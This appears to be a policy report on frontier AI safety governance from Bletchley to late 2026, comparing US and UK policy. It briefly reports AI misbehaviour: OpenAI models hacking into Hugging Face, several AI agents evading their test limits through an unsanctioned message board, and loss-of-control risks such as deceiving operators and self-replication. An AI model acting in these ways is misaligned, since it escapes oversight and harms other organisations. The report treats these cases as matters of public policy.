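# Did Other Governments Follow the US Retreat from Frontier AI Safety?

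## What had governments agreed about frontier AI by the end of 2024?

Frontier AI safety policy is government policy on severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Governments coordinated it internationally at summits at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, and then through a network of public testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States helped build all of this, then pulled out of much of it from January 2025. Whether other governments followed depends partly on what they had promised before then and how much of it they were legally required to keep.

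### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, describes them as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier in 2023 can therefore fall behind it without changing, as newer models overtake it.

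*Frontier risk* is severe harm from such models. Officials mostly had in mind help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, partly acknowledged that loss of control sounds like fiction. Her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. The paper also lists abilities worth testing for: deceiving human operators, self-copying without human help, and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. Frontier risk excludes biased decisions and breaches of privacy, though the summit texts cover them too.

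An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, whatever its name. The EU's equivalent is part of the European Commission's AI Office.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But they are a rough measure of danger, since better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model.

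Nearly everything that governments agreed on frontier AI between Bletchley and the end of 2024 was a *voluntary commitment*, meaning a public promise by a company or a government that no law enforces. Very little was a *binding rule*, meaning a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforcement power.

### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

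The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of these models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted that nobody fully understood those capabilities, which made them hard to predict.

The signatories undertook only to identify shared risks, build up the scientific evidence and develop policies at home, while recognising that national approaches might differ. The declaration does not require model testing, forbid any level of risk or set penalties. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa classes it as a political commitment in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. Its loose terms probably helped so many states, including the two main rivals, to accept one text.

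A smaller group, without China, went further on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that the potential risks of new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders ran some of the tests.

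The arrangement was voluntary and slow to take effect. Four major developers had agreed to give the UK's new institute access to their systems before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access seems to have improved afterwards, at least in the US. By autumn, the director of the US institute, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with her staff on tests.

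### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the Seoul summit together. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the ten countries that had met the companies at Bletchley (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), together with the EU, issued a declaration there backing the creation of safety institutes. Under an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science, cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts.

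The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, with the most specific language on frontier risk that so many governments had yet accepted. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without permission. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

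The ministers had agreed to look for thresholds but had not agreed on any. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* describes where to set them as an open technical problem, and the Paris summit as a common deadline for the institutes.

China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement, The Independent reported. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories and welcomes China's engagement, but does not explain why China didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministerial statement, though the EU's signature partly covers Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

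The leaders at Seoul also widened the subject by treating safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and much of the ministerial statement concerns investment, skills and access to AI. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS just before the San Francisco meeting, described a steady shift in the summits from safety towards adoption and innovation. CSIS expected safety to be only one of five topics in Paris. The shift had begun while Joe Biden was still president, which complicates any claim that Washington's later change of policy caused it.

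### The sixteen companies

Companies made the most detailed promises. On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai, which thus accepted more concrete terms than the Chinese government had.

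The full text, which the policy database AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered steps. The companies promised to:

1. assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside tests where appropriate;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted parties such as their home governments, and monitor how close each model comes;
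3. explain how they will keep risk below those thresholds, for example by guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy);
4. fix in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign staff, responsibilities and resources to it;
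7. publish how they are carrying it out, except where publication would add to the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
8. explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their models and their conduct.

Each company was also to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, showing how it had met these promises. This was new work for most of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts only three signatories with detailed policies already in place: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.)

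Only the fourth step could keep a product off the market, and it is a serious promise. But each company set its own thresholds, with whatever advice it thought appropriate, and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and no regulator could overrule its judgment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

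The frameworks justified his caution. A later METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists ten of the original sixteen companies. By then Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had issued other kinds of documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks and found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

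### Safety institutes and their network

AI safety institutes were the most solid thing governments built in this period, because they had staff and budgets. The UK and the US both announced theirs at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together and compares them with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. South Korea announced plans for its own institute at the Seoul summit.

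Most of the institutes were small. CSIS estimated that a typical budget was around $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. The British institute was the exception, with about £50 million a year.

Only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, had a regulatory role. The others were advisers, with no power over the companies whose models they tested. The UK institute's founding paper says that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The US institute had no statute of its own, and in October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to give it one before the end of the year.

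In Seoul, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo had proposed a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but were not founding members, and China was not a member. The members' joint mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities, and consisted almost entirely of plans.

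Its first results had little to do with frontier risk. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The testers examined general academic knowledge, a type of factual error and performance across languages. They did not test for help with weapons or for loss of control. They found that small differences in method can change a result, which matters when comparing national findings. Governments and foundations also announced $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and audio. Closer to the subject of the two summits, members agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment of an advanced system should have, including transparency and reproducibility.

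The United States kept the more sensitive work within its own government. At the same meeting, it announced a task force of US agencies to test models for dangers in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security.

### What the law required

Only the European Union had passed a binding law on frontier models. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so classes it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the classification rules applied only from 2 August 2025, and at the end of 2024 the Commission's AI Office still had to produce the code of practice that would set out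 the law's duties in detail.

By the end of 2024, no treaty dealt specifically with frontier AI safety. The Council of Europe had negotiated the first treaty on AI, which is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The United States had something in between. Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the commerce secretary to make developers report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The rules initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the later European threshold, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The reporting rules did not require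 companies to make a model safer or withhold it. Because the duty came from a presidential order rather than a statute written for AI, the next president could cancel it without Congress.

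## What did the United States give up, and how much has it taken back?

The United States first gave up the requirement that developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. Donald Trump ended it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, by revoking Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order. Three days later he signed a new order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

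This was a modest legal loss because the old duty covered only disclosure. The larger changes came over the rest of the year, in what officials said and what they asked their agencies to work on.

### The retreat during 2025

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety." The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

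The administration then changed the language its agencies used about AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In March the standards agency NIST, which housed the US AI safety institute, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. In June the commerce department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its old mission had been to advance the science of AI safety, and its new one was to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

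The AI Action Plan, a national strategy, followed in July. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations". But the plan also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

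State laws were harder to remove. The administration complained of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, but Congress twice declined to override the states, dropping the proposal from a budget bill and later from the annual defence bill, according to *Becoming Ungovernable*, an AI Central newsletter article. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, except those on child safety. Many legal experts expected court challenges to the order, according to the German Marshall Fund, because under the constitution only Congress can override state law.

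In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, in a four-page legislative framework. According to the law firm Pillsbury, by June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and a bipartisan draft bill to suspend some state laws was circulating. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not frontier risk.

### What survived

The strictest American rules on frontier developers now come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to a state office. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size, but the act gives legal force to an unenforceable promise that several of them made at Seoul. New York has a nearly identical law.

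Federal testing also survived. In February 2025 Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* relayed a report that the administration was about to gut the safety institute, but the institute continued under its new name, CAISI. In spring 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

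The United States also stayed in the international network of safety institutes that it had launched in San Francisco. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans who want American cooperation to avoid the phrase "AI safety" and talk about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead. If that advice is sound, a foreign government might change its vocabulary to keep working with Washington on the same risks.

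### Mythos and the June order

The partial return began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company offered it only to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

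By early May, the New York Times had reported that the White House might set up a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Hardin (2026) said in *White House working group on AI*, a statement for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, that this "could be a significant pivot". Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

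Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May alongside technology executives, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also describes an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

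On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. The main change cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30. Sacks then dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The text, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
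2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or approval before release.

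Biden's order singled out models trained with more than a publicly stated amount of computation. Trump's order uses a benchmark of what models can do, which is a better guide to danger, but the benchmark and its threshold are secret. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. But it is much narrower because it covers only cyber ability, so the order would not single out a model for being able to help make a biological weapon or evade its operators.

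Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but criticised the administration for coming late to a policy it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the commerce department went far beyond it, using its export control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security.

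Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after the administration had approved the wider release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. That is a fair account of these two launches, but there is less evidence of a general licensing system. Google, for example, simply gave the government early access to a cyber model in July, and nobody has shown what would happen to a company that refused.

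The left-leaning think tank accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It objects to the secrecy, the lack of court review and the administration's history with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over a contract. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute similarly called the NSA director's discretion under the June order a "dangerous precedent". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". These criticisms are compatible because the order binds nobody, but the commerce department can impose export controls on any company it chooses.

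The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Safety institutes abroad need early access to American models, so the answer could matter more to them than anything in the published order.

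The US may also not have enough people to do the testing. The Brennan Center found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

### The White House Accord

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Yet in late September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

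On 29 September, four days after Gold's column, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). All six had already joined the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined after the summit. Amazon and Microsoft had signed at Seoul but did not sign the accord.

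The accord has four voluntary steps, including internal controls on models, an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time.

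The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
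- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This comes close to addressing loss of control, which the June order left out. The outside audit also goes further than the commitments made in Seoul, where companies promised only to explain what part outsiders played. But none of the dated commitments obliges a company to withhold a dangerous model, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. In early December 2026 none of the deadlines had passed, so nobody could yet judge compliance.

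Trump still opposes global rules for AI. The American delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

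### How to tell whether another government followed

The United States moved at different speeds on different issues, so a single verdict on whether another country followed would hide most of what happened. This report therefore uses four separate measures.

| Measure | What would count as retreat | United States in 2025 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on frontier developers | Repealing, delaying or weakening legal duties, or dropping plans for them | Ended the federal reporting duty; state laws remained | Voluntary review and audits; export controls on one developer |
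| State testing capacity | Closing a safety institute, or cutting its staff, its access to models or its work on frontier risk | Kept the institute, with a focus on national security | Added a classified cyber benchmark |
| Official language | Replacing talk of severe risk with competitiveness framing, which presents AI mainly as a matter of growth and national advantage | Changed sharply | Security returned; growth still came first |
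| Support for international agreements | Refusing to sign, or leaving joint bodies | Refused to sign in Paris; stayed in the network | Rejected global regulation |

Official language is the weakest of the four measures because a minister can change it quickly. An institute that is renamed but keeps the same staff, budget and access to models has lost little. Cuts to a testing team matter more, even if official speeches stay the same.

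A government that makes the same change as Washington has not necessarily followed it. Within days of Vance's speech, the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the EU said it would drop a proposal to make it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied giving in to Vance and said the aim was to cut red tape. Her denial is weak evidence, since the EU would probably say the same if it had given in.

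The order of events is better evidence. In November 2024, two months before Trump took office, the EU's Budapest declaration called for a "simplification revolution" in regulation. His policies cannot have started that campaign, though American pressure may have sped it up or affected which rules the EU chose to cut. The date a government first proposed a change therefore matters, as well as the date it took effect.

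The order of events doesn't always show whether one government followed another. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so other governments had time to adjust before he acted. Two governments can also look like a leader and a follower when both are reacting to the same event. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model shortly before the Paris summit, and competition with China became more pressing for many leaders at once. The case that a government followed the US is stronger where its officials cite the American position, where Washington applied pressure, or where the government dropped a plan it had defended until the US changed course.

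The United States moved back towards testing models before release in 2026, which gives a further check on its influence. Governments that follow Washington should have done the same after June. But Mythos is a common cause here too, as it alarmed institutions abroad before Trump signed anything. In May, NHS England cited the model when it began closing hundreds of public code repositories.

A government may have kept its AI safety policy without resisting any pressure to change it. The EU's rules for the most capable models were already law before Trump took office and were due to apply from August 2025 without a new political decision. Passing a new law after January 2025, or defending an old one against a serious attempt to weaken it, is much stronger evidence of independence from the US.

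## Did the United Kingdom follow?

In January 2025 the United Kingdom had promised a binding rule on frontier developers but had not passed one, so it had none to repeal. The change in US policy helped stop the law in 2025, and the business secretary was still arguing against it in December 2026. But the government kept its testing institute, and under Prime Minister Andy Burnham it has put more money into testing and talked more openly about loss of control than the White House has.

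### The promised law

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government has acted on that promise. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) listed a ban on AI-made intimate images among his achievements as AI minister.

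Britain had left AI to its existing regulators, so the medicines regulator, for example, dealt with AI in medicine. The Tony Blair Institute saw merit in this approach in *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, written while the government was drafting its bill. But it noted that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical skill, and suggested that frontier models might need a more centralised approach to public safety. A general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon has no obvious sector regulator.

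In 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not given the safety institute the early access they had promised. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers, according to Computer Weekly.

In July 2024 the new government's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for Parliament, was more cautious than the manifesto. It said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation, but listed no AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Ministers had in mind a short, narrow bill that would mainly have required developers of the largest models to submit them to the institute for testing.

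Ministers never published the AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had planned to publish it before Christmas but were holding it back. Labour sources told the paper that the government wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

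The delay to the AI bill is the best evidence that Britain followed Washington. Ministers had defended the plan for a bill until the United States changed course, and people inside the governing party gave the American position as a reason for the delay. But these sources were anonymous, and the government already feared driving companies away before Trump's second term. A week before his inauguration, it published an AI growth plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who became the prime minister's AI adviser. The domestic copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries would also have slowed a broad bill under any American president.

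Backbenchers kept asking for a law. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators can audit a service that people provide but have no equivalent way to enforce rules on AI tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill.

Three weeks later a member of the House of Lords asked ministers why they were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety. The speaker said they hesitated because Britain feared impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic had all called for action, and Trump had just signed his order on voluntary reviews. A wish to stay close to Trump could explain why Britain had no binding duty in May 2026, but the fear of losing investment explains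 it at least as well.

### From safety to security

Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States renamed its own, so if ministers were following the American lead, as the timing suggests, they were responding to Vance's speech and the general mood in Washington.

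The government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The new name could also have narrowed the institute's work on frontier risk. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that the government had earlier taken AI safety to mean preventing harm from AI "whether accidental or deliberate". "Security" usually suggests a deliberate attacker, and a system that slips out of human control has none. But the institute kept working on such risks. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on making AI systems do what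 people intend, and its warnings to the prime minister in November 2026 were largely about loss of control.

Britain did retreat on bias and rights, which lie outside frontier risk. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described serious risks to equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The committee said that the government had focused on the benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, "especially around national security". The government had not replied by 17 November, three days after the deadline.

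The institute itself has grown stronger. Its budget was already far larger than the typical institute's in 2024, and Narayan said in October 2026 that it had over a hundred technical experts. The November 2026 Budget set aside £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last spending review. Both sums cover several programmes, so the institute's share must be smaller.

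The institute's weak point is that it still cannot demand access to models. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, praised its technical ability but said it depended on the companies' cooperation and had no link to regulatory action. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm.

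The institute clearly has some access to new models. In October 2026 the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest generation, after work with leading developers and the US government. Trump's June order gives the US government a say in who sees a powerful model early, so British access now seems to depend partly on the US government as well as on the companies.

### Burnham's turn

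Burnham became prime minister in 2026 and gave AI a higher place in government. His AI minister, Narayan, attends cabinet. Burnham raised AI at the United Nations in September and told the Labour Party conference that he would be "clear-eyed" about its risks.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes how several AI agents got round their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked which reporting rules covered such an event and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected to Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

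The UK government had not settled its position. According to Breese's openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (8 October 2026), ministers were presenting Britain as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Four days later Narayan announced a set of measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets them out:

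- The government would extend two pilots in which frontier models look for weaknesses in its own systems. They had already helped to find and fix over a thousand.
- It would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.
- It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.
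- The cyber security centre and the AI institute would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.
- It would support companies that check developers' claims about how they built and tested a system, with details to come later.

Loss of control over AI had reached the government's legislative agenda for the first time. But the wording was almost entirely tentative, and the bill mainly regulates the organisations that run essential services. Requiring a hospital to prepare for a rogue AI agent is useful, but it places no obligation on the company that made the agent.

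In his speech that day Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison also supports his critics, because Parliament gave those inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute has no such right over models.

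The government may since have moved to close that gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an UnHerd article of 24 October, reports that it had tabled a new clause to the cyber bill the week before. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, this would go further than the bill that ministers shelved in 2025. The clause has had very little attention, and the government did not mention it when it summarised the bill on 30 November. Parliament had not yet passed the bill at that point, so the clause was not in force.

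### The letter and the Manchester Compact

On 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took services offline as a precaution, but regular payments continued. Three days later Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. According to the transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026), there was no evidence at that point that they had taken personal data.

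He then read from a letter he had received the day before from the directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces passages in which the directors report evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

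Burnham published the letter the same afternoon. At the prime minister's request, a body that the government had renamed to stress security was publicly warning about loss of control. The renaming does not seem to have stopped it from speaking out.

He also proposed an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives as follows:

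1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

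The second and third could become rules fairly easily, and the third goes further than the Seoul commitments. The first is the most important and the hardest. It describes a result that the institute itself says nobody can yet guarantee for more powerful systems. The fourth is too vague to enforce. None of the four sets a point at which a developer must stop, although sixteen companies accepted that principle in Seoul.

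The institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, set up a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they see in their own research. Earlier in November he joined a call on AI chaired by the French president, Emmanuel Macron (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026).

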